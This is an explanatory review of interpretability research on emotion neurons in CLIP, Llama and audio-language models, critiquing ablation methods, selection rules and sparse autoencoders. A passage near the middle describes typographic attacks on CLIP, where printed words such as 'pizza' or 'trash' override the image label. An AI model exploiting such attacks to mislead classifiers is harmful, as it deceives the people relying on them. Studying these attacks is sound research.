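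The approximation leaves out where things are in the picture. CLIP pools the positions through an attention step that weights some more than others, and this step becomes linear, apart from a constant, only if all positions look alike. Goh and colleagues call their simplification "somewhat extreme". To check it, they raised the activation of the top neuron for each emotion word they published while CLIP processed a blank image, and confirmed that the word's score went up. This supports the sign of the largest weight, but it doesn't test the other neurons in a combination or whether the combination works on photographs.

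A program can also use the formula in reverse, searching for the text that scores highest with a chosen image neuron. For the happiness neuron, the resulting text included phrases about bright smiles, and for the jail neuron it included words like "inmate" and "corrections". The researchers say they cherry-picked these examples from a set of 28.

An attribution with 2,560 weights is too long to read, so Goh and colleagues reduced each one to a sparse code. They took a list of emotion words from a 1982 article on a "feeling wheel" and put each word into three sentences, such as "i am feeling jealous" and "a photo of me with a jealous expression on my face". They then fitted a sparse logistic regression to identify the emotion word from the attribution using as few neurons as possible, and removed by hand the neurons that respond to bigrams (pairs of adjacent letters or words). This table shows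 some of the published codes.

| Emotion word | Image neurons in its sparse code |
|---|---|
| Jealous | success + grumpy |
| Bored | relaxed + grumpy |
| Surprised | celebration + shock |
| Interested | question mark + heart |
| Inquisitive | question mark + shocked |
| Intimate | soft smile + heart − sick |

The codes are closer to contrasts than to definitions, because the regression favours neurons that distinguish one emotion word from the others on the list. If a "sad face" neuron contributed equally to every unpleasant emotion, it would do little to separate jealousy from boredom and might appear in neither code. Sparse fitting can also drop a neuron that duplicates another, such as the weaker of two sentiment cells. "Success + grumpy" is therefore good evidence of what sets "jealous" apart in CLIP, but weaker evidence of everything that contributes to its score.

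*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that the CLIP version Goh and colleagues studied correctly classified 51.1 per cent of the photographs in a standard facial-emotion test when its classifier weights came only from the category names. A linear probe trained on labelled faces, using the same network's image features, reached 68.1 per cent. Some of this gap may come from the probe learning the habits of the people who labelled the faces. Still, the image features held a good deal of usable information about expressions that the weights from the names missed.

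### Valence and arousal again

Goh and colleagues also looked for a simpler structure behind the emotion words. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each attribution as a mixture of a few shared patterns, none in negative amounts. With two patterns, the method roughly recovered valence and arousal. With seven, it nearly recovered a familiar list of basic feelings (happy, surprised, sad, bad, disgusted, fearful and angry), except that a group of words about affection, including "loving" and "lonely", replaced "disgusted".

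They give no correlation with human ratings for this match. The match also involves no pictures, because each attribution is the text's vector multiplied by a fixed matrix. The pattern could therefore come entirely from how the text encoder arranges emotion words.

Human ratings of pictures provide better evidence that CLIP's image vectors encode valence and arousal. In *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision-Language Representations of Built Environments*, Yonekura, Kohda and colleagues (2026) collected 1,544 photographs of rooms, streets and other built spaces, without people or text. Japanese adults rated how pleasant or arousing each one felt, with about 120 ratings per image on each scale. A linear model using all 512 numbers of a CLIP image vector explained 86.5 per cent of the variance in valence and 80.7 per cent in arousal on images it had not seen. With a similar network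 trained on images without captions, the figures were 77.6 and 74.5 per cent.

Images close together in CLIP's space were also more alike in valence than in arousal. Some of this difference may come from the raters, who agreed less about arousal. These readings use weighted sums over the whole vector, so they support using directions as units but don't show whether any single neuron tracks valence. They also concern how a place makes a viewer feel, not the expression on a face in the picture.

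### Correlations, cues and the people in the picture

Some neurons in the sparse codes reflect harmless associations. A lightning neuron contributes to "powerful", a painting neuron to "creative", a neuron for destruction to "let down", and a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012 to "embarrassed". Other associations are troubling. The code for "accepted" includes a neuron for LGBT symbols, the one for "confident" a neuron for overweight people, and the one for "pressured" a neuron for Asian culture. If the bilinear approximation holds, signs of Asian culture in a photograph will raise its score for "pressured" even if everyone in it looks relaxed. A separate neuron responds to the words "Horror" and "Afraid" and also to "Islam" and "Muslim", so someone who used it to detect fear would also flag pictures about Islam.

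The minus sign in "intimate" can also mislead. In its announcement of the research, OpenAI calls this understanding of intimacy reductive because it excludes tender moments with a loved one who is ill. A photograph of a couple in a hospital ward might score lower because it shows illness, even though the illness is what makes it moving.

These findings are also a reason to read neurons. A short list of named neurons shows that an Asian culture neuron contributes to "pressured", which an accuracy score would not show. The list may still miss other problems, because the researchers shortened it twice, once by regression and once by hand.

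Even without biased associations, the neurons detect cues of an emotion, which may not match what the person feels. Goh and colleagues make this point, citing a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues on how unreliably facial expressions indicate feelings. People smile when they are nervous, and actors cry on demand. Written cues are even less reliable. A cheerful psychologist standing in front of a sign that reads "depression" might strongly activate the "mental illness" neuron, because the picture is about depression.

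Written words can also outweigh the rest of a picture in CLIP's classifications. Goh and colleagues printed the word "pizza" eight times over a photograph of a chihuahua, and CLIP's top label changed from chihuahua, at 17.5 per cent, to pizza, at 83.7 per cent. They tried several such attacks on 1,000 images each. Adding the word "trash" made CLIP label the image a waste container in about 95 per cent of cases, while adding dollar signs made it choose "piggy bank" in only 36 per cent. They didn't test emotion words, but the emotion neurons also respond to text. Adding "Wonderful" to negative reviews had a similar effect on the classifier built on the sentiment LSTM.

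### Concepts without a neuron, and neurons without a visible effect

The neurons found in CLIP don't cover all its concepts. CLIP can often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI found no San Francisco neuron and no simple combination of neurons, such as "California" and "city", that represents it. The researchers suspect that the information is encoded as a direction in CLIP's activations or as some more complicated shape. Emotions could be encoded in the same way, so failing to find a neuron for guilt, for example, would not show that CLIP cannot recognise it.

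Goh and colleagues also don't report removing an emotion neuron to see what CLIP loses. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) suggests that such a test could easily mislead. In the CLIP models they studied, which use a transformer to process images, many neurons encode the same concept, so ablating one reveals little because others compensate. When they replaced the activations of all the neurons in a layer with averages and let the rest of the network respond, CLIP's accuracy on an object-recognition test was 52.3 per cent. When they removed only the part of those neurons' influence that passes through later attention heads to the output, so that nothing downstream could compensate, accuracy fell to 29.6 per cent.

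With this second measure, each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2 per cent of images, and a neuron often moved the model's output towards several unrelated concepts. An emotion neuron might therefore have a large effect on a few images but almost none on average. The mixing of concepts, which Goh and colleagues also found in their own CLIP models, makes it harder still to read an emotion from a single neuron.

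Recent studies of models that take in images and produce text have mostly moved to units larger than a single neuron. *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (2026) selects, for each emotion, the most selective 0.5 per cent of neurons in the MLP layers of the part that generates text. *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that neurons earlier in processing encode causes, such as "killing", and later ones encode the emotion itself, such as "angry". *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) adds an emotion vector at every image position while a model processes a picture of a face, and measures whether the model becomes more likely to name that emotion.

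## Sets of emotion neurons in language and speech models

Radford and colleagues identified a single neuron, and researchers studying CLIP could describe in a few words what each emotion neuron responds to. In current language and speech models, researchers usually score every neuron in the MLP layers and call the top 0.5 or 1 per cent the model's emotion neurons. They then mask the neurons for one emotion, setting them all to zero while the model runs, and check whether the model gets worse at recognising that emotion.

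A claim about a set of emotion neurons differs from the earlier claims, since the set can contain thousands of neurons and nobody examines them one by one. Finding such a set also proves little, because any ranking of neurons has a top 1 per cent, even with shuffled emotion labels. The evidence has to come from how researchers choose the neurons and what happens when they mask those neurons.

### Four ways to choose the neurons

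The usual rules start from the same count. A researcher runs the model on labelled examples and records how often each neuron fires, meaning that its activation is above zero, in the examples of each emotion. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) compare four ways of turning these firing rates into a ranking. If P(e) is a neuron's firing rate for emotion e, the rules are:

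- Frequency: rank neurons by P(e) itself.
- Entropy: divide each rate by the sum of the neuron's rates, which gives shares p(e), and compute −Σ p(e) log p(e). A low value means that the firing is concentrated on few emotions.
- Deviation from the mean: take the absolute difference between P(e) and the neuron's average rate over all emotions.
- Contrast: subtract the neuron's second-highest rate from its highest, and assign the neuron to the emotion with the highest.

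Suppose a model has four neurons and the data contain three emotions.

| Neuron | Rate for anger | Rate for sadness | Rate for joy | Entropy | Deviation for anger | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 94% | 93% | 1.10 | 1 point | 1 point |
| B | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 3 points | 4 points |
| C | 60% | 30% | 30% | 1.04 | 20 points | 30 points |
| D | 70% | 65% | 0% | 0.69 | 25 points | 5 points |

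A researcher seeking a single anger neuron would choose A by frequency, B by entropy, C by contrast and D by deviation. Neuron A fires on nearly everything. Neuron B fires only on angry text, but so rarely that masking it might change nothing. Neuron D separates anger from joy but hardly from sadness. Because the deviation rule ignores the sign of the difference, D would also rank as a joy neuron, with a deviation of 45 points, although it never fires on joyful text.

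### One rule, opposite results

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, applied the entropy rule to two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion weights. To get many texts that each contain one emotion, they had another language model write short dialogues on 5,040 topics, each "vividly" conveying anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise. About 294,000 dialogues passed a check by three models. They used 95 per cent of these to find the neurons and the rest to test the effect of masking them.

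The smaller model has 32 MLP layers of 14,336 neurons each, so the 1 per cent with the lowest entropy comes to about 4,600 neurons. Lee and colleagues counted between 1,070 and 1,882 neurons per emotion, with the fewest for surprise and the most for anger. The counts for the six emotions add up to 9,069, so each selected neuron counts towards about two emotions on average.

Masking the disgust neurons in the smaller model cut its accuracy on disgust from 96.11 to 37.22 per cent. Masking the happiness neurons had almost no effect on happiness, and masking the anger neurons slightly raised accuracy on anger. In the larger model, masking the disgust neurons made almost no difference, while masking the surprise neurons lowered accuracy on surprise from 93.17 to 73.83 per cent. Lee and colleagues suggest that other neurons compensate where masking has little effect. They may be right, but this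 makes it hard to test whether the masked neurons are emotion neurons, because both a large drop in accuracy and no drop would fit the claim.

The paper doesn't report masking a random set of neurons the same size as the disgust set, which would have shown how much of the drop in accuracy on disgust comes from the number of neurons masked. Masking the larger anger set left accuracy on anger intact, so losing that many neurons doesn't by itself ruin accuracy.

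In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same 8-billion-weight model, an entropy rule and a 1 per cent cut-off, but tested on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. Zeroing an emotion's neurons raised accuracy on that emotion for five of the six emotions, by 1.2 to 7.9 points. Accuracy on disgust rose by 3.5 points, whereas Lee and colleagues saw it fall by 59 points. Replacing the neurons' activations with an average from the same layer raised accuracy for four of the six emotions.

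The two groups probably masked different neurons, since each searched its own data. Zheng and colleagues' published entropy formula also omits the step that turns firing rates into shares. If their code omits it too, a neuron like A in the table, which fires on almost everything, would get a low entropy and could be included in the set.

Zheng and colleagues blame the masking. They think zeroing makes other neurons compensate, so they propose weakening the neurons instead, in three steps:

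1. For each neuron, they take the difference between its average activation on texts with the target emotion and on other texts, divide it by its overall average, and keep the top 10 per cent.
2. They multiply each activation by 1 − αA/A_max, where A is the neuron's activation, A_max its maximum, and α the strength of the mask. With α = 0.5, a neuron at its maximum loses half its activation, and one at a tenth of its maximum loses 5 per cent.
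3. They check accuracy on a development set. If it hasn't fallen, they raise the selection threshold and α.

With this method, accuracy fell by 7.9 to 14.3 points on the test set and by 6.4 to 12.4 points on a second collection of emotional dialogue.

The third step undermines the test. If researchers adjust a mask until accuracy falls, the fall is poor evidence that they found the right neurons. The damage carries over to new texts, but damage from any strong disturbance might do the same. The method also changes both the selection rule and the mask, so the comparison can't show that the improvement came from gentler masking. Putting random neurons through the same adjustment would be a fairer test, but Zheng and colleagues report no such control.

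### Better selection in speech models

Zhao and colleagues compared the selection rules in three open models that take in speech and answer in text. They used three collections of recordings, each with five emotions, and asked the models to pick the emotion from a numbered list whose order changed at random. Without masking, the models were right 45 to 65 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. For each emotion, the researchers masked 0.5 per cent of the neurons by setting them to zero. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first for the emotion whose neurons they masked and then, after the slash, the average for the other four.

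| Selection rule | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random set | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Frequency | −7.6 / −7.3 | +0.3 / −0.6 | −34.6 / −35.3 |
| Entropy | +1.0 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −6.5 / −1.9 |
| Deviation | −13.1 / +0.2 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −15.2 / −2.0 |
| Contrast | −13.5 / +1.8 | −11.7 / +0.4 | −14.6 / +0.7 |

In Audio Flamingo 3, masking the neurons chosen by the frequency rule, which are the most frequently active, hurt performance on every emotion about equally, as expected from the example of neuron A. Masking those chosen by the entropy rule had little effect in two of the models, as expected if that rule selects many neurons like B. Masking those chosen by the deviation and contrast rules greatly reduced performance on the intended emotion and had small effects on the others.

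These results offer a simpler explanation for what Zheng and colleagues saw. Zhao and colleagues also used plain zeroing, and it worked as expected when they selected neurons with a better rule. This explanation is tentative because speech models may differ from text models, and the entropy rule did find neurons that mattered for disgust in Lee and colleagues' data.

Raising the activations of the deviation and contrast sets, instead of zeroing them, increased accuracy on the matching emotion by about 2 to 3 points. A related team applied the approach to generated speech in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues, 2026). Changing the emotion neurons made the generated speech more likely to convey the intended emotion, including for speakers whose recordings the researchers had not used to find the neurons.

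Masking shows what a set does, but monitoring also requires combining thousands of activations into one reading. Zhao and colleagues tried something similar. While the model listened, they averaged the activity of each emotion's set, converted the averages into weights, and strengthened each set in proportion to its weight. Accuracy should have risen clearly if the averages reliably indicated the speaker's emotion, but at the strongest setting it changed by −0.6 to +1.4 points. The researchers suspect that the sets interfere with each other when strengthened together, so this is only weak evidence against using the averages as readings.

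### Neurons ranked by their push on a direction

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how a model expresses emotion rather than how it recognises it. They gave Llama-3.2-3B 480 descriptions of everyday events, written without emotion words, and told it to reply in one of six emotions. For each emotion, they computed an emotion vector at every layer by taking the average residual stream at the end of that emotion's prompts and subtracting the average over all six emotions.

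They then ranked neurons by how far each one pushes the stream along this vector. Each MLP neuron adds its output weights, multiplied by its activation, to the stream. Suppose the anger vector is (0.6, 0.8). A neuron with output weights (0.2, 0.1) has a projection of 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20 on this vector, so with an activation of 3 it contributes 0.6. A neuron with output weights (0.5, 1.0) has a projection of 0.30 + 0.80 = 1.10, so with an activation of 1 it contributes 1.1 and ranks higher.

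Wang and colleagues first find a direction and then use it to decide which neurons matter, so the neuron is no longer the only unit. A neuron can rank high without being selective. One that fired equally on every prompt but always pushed towards anger would still count as an anger neuron, although we could learn nothing about the prompt from its activation.

Wang and colleagues tested the ranking on new scenarios by zeroing the top k neurons in each layer. Their emotion score sums the stream's projection onto the emotion vector over all layers. The score fell sharply at k = 2 and k = 4 (56 and 112 neurons across the model's 28 layers), then levelled off up to k = 128. Zeroing random neurons had a negligible effect, averaged over ten draws.

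Some of this fall follows from the design. Wang and colleagues chose the neurons that contribute most along a vector, then scored movement along the same vector. Random neurons contribute in many different directions, so zeroing a random set of the same size should lower the score less. The result does show that the later layers don't fully restore what the zeroed neurons contributed. The researchers report the score after zeroing but not the text, so it's unclear whether an angry reply becomes less angry.

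They also repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, where the levelling-off looks different. With four neurons per layer, the score fell on average by only about a third as much as with 128, and the fall was still growing at 512. Qwen's emotion scores thus depend on many more neurons than the Llama curve suggests. The random control was also less reassuring for attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. Zeroing one random head per layer lowered the score by 129, more than the average fall of 107 from zeroing the top-ranked head for each emotion. In larger sets, zeroing the chosen heads lowered the score more than zeroing random ones.

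Wang and colleagues did examine the text when they strengthened units instead of removing them. They added emotion-specific activity to selected neurons and attention heads throughout the model, using prompts that did not ask for any emotion. They then used another language model, with manual checks, to classify the replies. In Llama, 99.65 per cent of replies were classified as having the intended emotion. In Qwen, with twice the added activity, the figure was 66 per cent overall and only 18 per cent for anger. The method can clearly steer a model, but how well it works depends on the model and the emotion.

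### What masking can establish

Worse recognition of anger after masking a set of neurons does not by itself show that they are anger neurons. Recognition could also get worse because the mask covers too many neurons, covers neurons the model needs for everything it does, or changes the model's overall tendency to output "anger".

Several groups besides Zhao and colleagues have used random sets of the same size to control for the number of neurons. In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, same-size random masks had only mild effects. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) reports that random sets had to be much larger than the selected ones before accuracy on emotions declined. It also found that replacing an emotion word such as "angry" with a synonym selected largely the same neurons, so they don't just track one word. *What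 Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found only small, scattered losses on emotional speech after ablating random neurons in a general audio model.

A chosen set of units can affect a task more than random sets do without being specific to that task, as Huang (2026) shows in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* Huang chose five attention heads in the language model GPT-2 by their effect on a word-copying task. On new examples, zeroing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads. But doing so also lowered the log-probability of the right answer on an arithmetic task, by about two-thirds as much. The heads' extra effect on copying, compared with arithmetic, was not clearly larger than that of random heads, and it shrank in a larger rerun.

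The losses on other emotions in Zhao and colleagues' table are more informative than the random sets, because an anger set and a sadness set chosen by the same rule have the same size and probably similar levels of activity. Even so, each set mainly affects its own emotion. But Zhao, Lee, Wang, Zheng and their colleagues don't report how masking emotion neurons affects unrelated abilities, such as transcribing speech or answering factual questions. A neuron that matters mainly for anger among the five emotions tested could also matter for many other abilities.

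Huang also recommends measuring the probability of the right answer as well as accuracy, because accuracy can hide changes when a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. A model could become much less sure that a dialogue is happy and still answer "happiness", so the finding that masking happiness neurons changed almost nothing may understate their effect.

Another weakness of accuracy on one emotion is that it measures recall but not precision. If masking makes a model less likely to answer "anger" in close cases, the model will miss more angry recordings but also mislabel fewer others as angry, so its accuracy on other emotions may rise. This seems to be part of what happened with the contrast rule, where accuracy on the other emotions rose in all three speech models. Each test had equal numbers of recordings for five emotions, so a loss of 13.5 points on one and an average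 gain of 1.75 on the other four lowers Qwen2.5-Omni's overall accuracy by only 1.3 points. The neurons clearly influence the answer, but some of that influence may be on how the model chooses between labels rather than on how it detects anger in a voice.

Zhao and colleagues searched for neurons using only recordings that the model had classified correctly, to avoid noise from its mistakes. In those recordings, the speaker's labelled emotion always matches the answer the model is about to give, so the search would select a neuron for either one. Recordings that the model misclassified could help to tell the two kinds of neuron apart.

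Masking alone can't show whether a neuron responds to anger or to a common cue to anger, such as loudness. Angry speech is often loud, so a loudness neuron might fire more for anger than for any other emotion, and masking it could make anger harder for the model to recognise. Researchers could test for this by making calm recordings louder and angry ones quieter.

Overlap between the sets also casts doubt on their names. Lee and colleagues found that the anger and disgust sets in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model overlapped by 48 per cent, while the happiness set overlapped with each of them by only 4 to 8 per cent. After they masked the disgust neurons, the model mostly mislabelled disgust as anger. Some of the shared neurons may respond to disapproval in general. In Wang and colleagues' study, the average overlap between the neurons chosen for different emotions was about 6 per cent.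 The amount of overlap therefore depends partly on the model and the method used to select neurons.

### Changing the data, the prompt or the language

In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) applied the entropy rule to several datasets, including tweets, dialogues and descriptions of personal events. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model and in Gemma-2-9B, each dataset yielded roughly 100 to 300 neurons per layer for each emotion, but only about 10 to 20 per layer were common to all the datasets. Without an instruction to identify the emotion, the number of shared neurons in Llama fell below 10, so some of them probably respond to the instruction. The emotion a neuron seemed to represent could also change with the prompt.

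This overlap is small but larger than chance would produce. If each of five datasets picked 200 of a layer's 14,336 neurons at random, the chance of any neuron appearing in all five would be less than one in 100,000. A strict cut-off also makes the datasets seem to disagree more than they do, because a neuron in the top 1 per cent for tweets and the top 2 per cent for dialogues counts as not shared. When Zhao and colleagues masked neurons found in one collection of recordings and tested on another, many of the emotion-specific losses reappeared, though unevenly and least reliably for neutral speech.

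Results across languages are similarly mixed. In *Lost in Activations*, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) ran XLM-R, a multilingual model trained to classify emotions in English, on Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian. They looked for emotion-sensitive neurons, whose activation varied strongly between emotions. About 15 per cent of these were "polyglot", with high average activation for the same emotion in all four languages, and about 35 per cent were active in only one language.

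Singh and colleagues did no ablation, so these figures describe correlations. The model also classified emotions poorly, scoring between 0.35 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of the model's output at its next-to-last layer, which belong to the residual stream, whose axes need not be meaningful. The overall pattern of activity was more alike across languages than the polyglot share would lead one to expect, with a correlation of 0.94 between Dutch and Slovenian and 0.77 between Dutch and Arabic.

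Masking experiments on speech in 12 languages suggest that searching for emotion neurons in several languages at once helps. Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, found that the sets chosen separately for each language barely overlapped, although the full rankings were weakly to moderately correlated. After about 50 recordings, adding more in the same language hardly helped. On new languages, sets chosen by combining evidence from eight languages generally worked at least as well as the best single-language set. Among the highest-ranked neurons, only 30 to 59 per cent of the emotion-related variation in firing was common to all the languages. The rest may reflect differences between the recordings as much as between the languages, because each language's recordings came from a different collection.

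Directions transferred between datasets more easily than neuron sets. Maheswaran and Desarkar computed a direction for each emotion from each dataset, and those for the same emotion were closely aligned. A direction from one dataset could also replace one from another with little loss of accuracy in deciding which of two texts expressed the emotion. That test is easier than choosing among six emotions, and they didn't run it on the neuron sets. They chose probes over neurons for their main experiments, partly because a single neuron often responds to several concepts. Such a neuron could be selected for anger in one dataset but not in another, depending on what else the texts are about.

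## Polysemantic neurons and the case for sparse dictionaries

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. If a neuron fires on angry texts and also on recipes, its activation alone doesn't show which of the two the model is processing. Such neurons are the main reason many researchers stopped reading single neurons and began training sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The theory behind this change is convincing. But some experiments that favour SAE features compare them with coordinates that nobody should expect to be meaningful, and others use scores that SAEs trained on a random network can also reach.

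### Several facets or several meanings

A neuron can respond to many kinds of input without being polysemantic. CLIP's happiness neuron, for example, responds to smiles and to the word "joy", which are facets of one concept. Goh and colleagues describe a polysemantic neuron, in an older image classifier, that responds to both cars and the heads of cats. Feature visualization produced a complete cat's head, with whiskers, as well as the chrome and corners of a car. They concluded that the neuron detects "cat or car", and not something the two have in common, such as headlights that look a little like eyes.

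The precision of a polysemantic neuron depends on what else is in the data. Suppose a neuron fires on every sad face and every train. In a collection with 100 sad faces and 10 trains, its precision as a sadness detector is 91 per cent. The same neuron has a precision of 10 per cent if the collection has 900 trains instead.

Goh and colleagues checked 50 neurons from the layer of CLIP that contains the emotion neurons. They interpreted 76 per cent as responding to one concept. Another 18 per cent were polysemantic, though each facet made sense, and they couldn't interpret the remaining 6 per cent. Because the sample is small, the true share of single-concept neurons could be anywhere from 64 to 88 per cent, and the share of polysemantic ones from about 7 to 29 per cent. Most neurons in this layer therefore seem readable one at a time, at least when they fire strongly.

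Some of CLIP's polysemantic neurons respond to concepts that overlap superficially, for instance in their spelling. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call these neurons "conjoined" because the neuron responds to each concept more widely than the overlap alone would explain. They suggest that such neurons may be left over from early in training, when the network couldn't yet tell the words apart, but they haven't ruled out coincidence. An emotion neuron of this kind might also respond to an unrelated concept with a similar spelling, as when a neuron for joy responds to joysticks.

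It isn't always clear whether a neuron responds to several unrelated things or to one topic. The CLIP neuron that responds to "Horror" and "Afraid" and also to "Islam" may be polysemantic, or it may represent a single prejudiced topic, since the captions that CLIP learned from probably connected Islam with fear. In either case, using the neuron to detect fear would produce the same false alarms on content about Islam.

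### How a neuron's meaning can change with the dataset

A neuron can also seem to have one clear meaning when a researcher looks at only one kind of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model that summarises each sentence in 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and read the sentences that gave it the highest values. For neuron 221, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported a historical event. In the top sentences from novels, characters took things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

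To find out how common this was, two people checked each set of ten sentences for a pattern, without knowing whether it contained a neuron's top sentences or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the neurons' sets but only 14 per cent of the random ones. Across four datasets, however, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

Sets of top sentences for random directions did just as well as those for neurons, with 82 per cent showing a pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences in the same direction can be about songs in one dataset and battles in another.

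This is weak evidence against neurons in hidden layers, because the 768 numbers are coordinates of the model's final output and, like those of the residual stream, need not mean anything individually. But the apparent meaning of any unit, including an SAE feature, may not carry over to another dataset. A "disappointment" unit found in product reviews might respond to broken objects in novels. Some meanings did hold up across datasets. For about 2 per cent of pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more frequent, or steadily less frequent, in all four datasets as the neuron's activation rose, which is far more often than chance would produce.

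### Three emotions on two neurons

The superposition hypothesis explains why a network might have polysemantic neurons. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_m f_m

where x is the activity of a layer with n neurons, each f is the direction of one concept, and each a is the strength of that concept in the current input. There are many more concepts than neurons, so m is much larger than n, but most of the strengths are zero on any given input.

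Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent joy, anger and sadness. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart, for example at (0.71, 0.71) for joy, (−0.97, 0.26) for anger and (0.26, −0.97) for sadness. The first neuron then fires for joy and, more weakly, for sadness. If its activation is 0.71, the input could contain joy at strength 1 or sadness at strength 2.7. The second neuron fires for joy and, more weakly, for anger. An observer who sees only that one of the neurons is firing therefore can't tell which emotion is present.

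Projecting the activity onto the three directions solves the problem. For joy alone, the projection onto the joy direction is 0.50 + 0.50 = 1. The projection onto the anger direction is −0.69 + 0.18, or about −0.5, and the projection onto the sadness direction is the same. A ReLU sets both negative values to zero, which leaves only the joy reading. This table shows the readings for several inputs.

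| Emotions present (strength) | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Joy reading | Anger reading | Sadness reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy (1) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anger (1) | −0.97 | 0.26 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sadness (1) | 0.26 | −0.97 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Joy (1), sadness (1) | 0.97 | −0.26 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Joy (2), sadness (1) | 1.67 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Joy (1), anger (1), sadness (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

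The readings are correct when only one emotion is present. When joy and sadness occur together at equal strength, as in a fond farewell, both readings fall to half their correct values. When the joy is twice as strong, the sadness reading falls to zero. The sadness could still be recovered, because only one combination of joy and sadness produces the activity (1.67, 0.45), but simple projection doesn't recover it. When all three emotions are equally strong, they cancel out, and no method could distinguish the result from a text without emotion.

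Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at once. Real layers also have far more dimensions than the one in this example. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions (the projection of one unit-length direction onto another) typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, compared with 0.5 here. Two concepts therefore barely interfere with each other, though weak interference from many concepts can still add up.

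A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If the layer represented only joy, at (0.71, 0.71), and sadness, at (0.71, −0.71), the first neuron would fire equally for both, even though the layer has a dimension for each emotion and projection would recover both perfectly. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction, treating polysemanticity as a property of one neuron and superposition as a property of a whole layer, and notes that neurons can be polysemantic even in a network with random weights.

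### What a sparse autoencoder computes

In the toy layer, we chose the three directions ourselves. In a real network nobody knows them, and an SAE tries to learn them from the network's activity alone. The version that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes the activation of each feature i from the layer's activity x:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

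Here wᵢ is a list of learned weights, one for each coordinate of x, and bᵢ is a learned constant. A negative bᵢ means that the feature stays at zero unless the activity matches its weights well enough. The decoder then rebuilds the activity from the features:

x̂ = c + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + f_F(x) d_F

where x̂ is the reconstruction, F is the number of features in the dictionary, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and c is a learned constant vector. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to minimise the average, over many inputs, of

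‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + f₂(x)‖d₂‖ + … + f_F(x)‖d_F‖)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty on the activations, and λ sets its weight. The penalty multiplies each activation by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the feature's direction, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling every direction. Some other SAEs have no penalty and instead keep only the k largest activations on each input.

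The penalty pushes the SAE towards the emotion directions rather than the neurons. Rebuilding joy from the two neuron axes takes an activation of 0.71 on each, so the penalty is 1.41λ. For anger and sadness it is about 1.22λ. With the three emotion directions in the dictionary, each emotion alone has a penalty of only λ and no error. But if joy and sadness occur together at strength 1, this simple encoder gives each an activation of 0.5, so the reconstruction has half the right length and the squared error is 0.25. Real SAEs make errors too. The smallest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had about a million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on the average word-piece, and it accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activity. The features could leave out some of the model's information about emotion.

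### Features and neurons compared in Claude and CLIP

For 82 per cent of the sampled SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. This suggests that the SAE does more than duplicate neurons, as it must to be of much use. A neuron with a lower correlation could still respond to the feature's concept among others. If units simply switched on and off, a neuron that fired whenever the feature did, and on eleven times as much other text, would have a correlation of about 0.29. But Templeton and colleagues found almost no resemblance between the features and what the best-matching neurons responded to. Some of the mismatch may arise because the features come from the residual stream, which also contains the output of attention layers.

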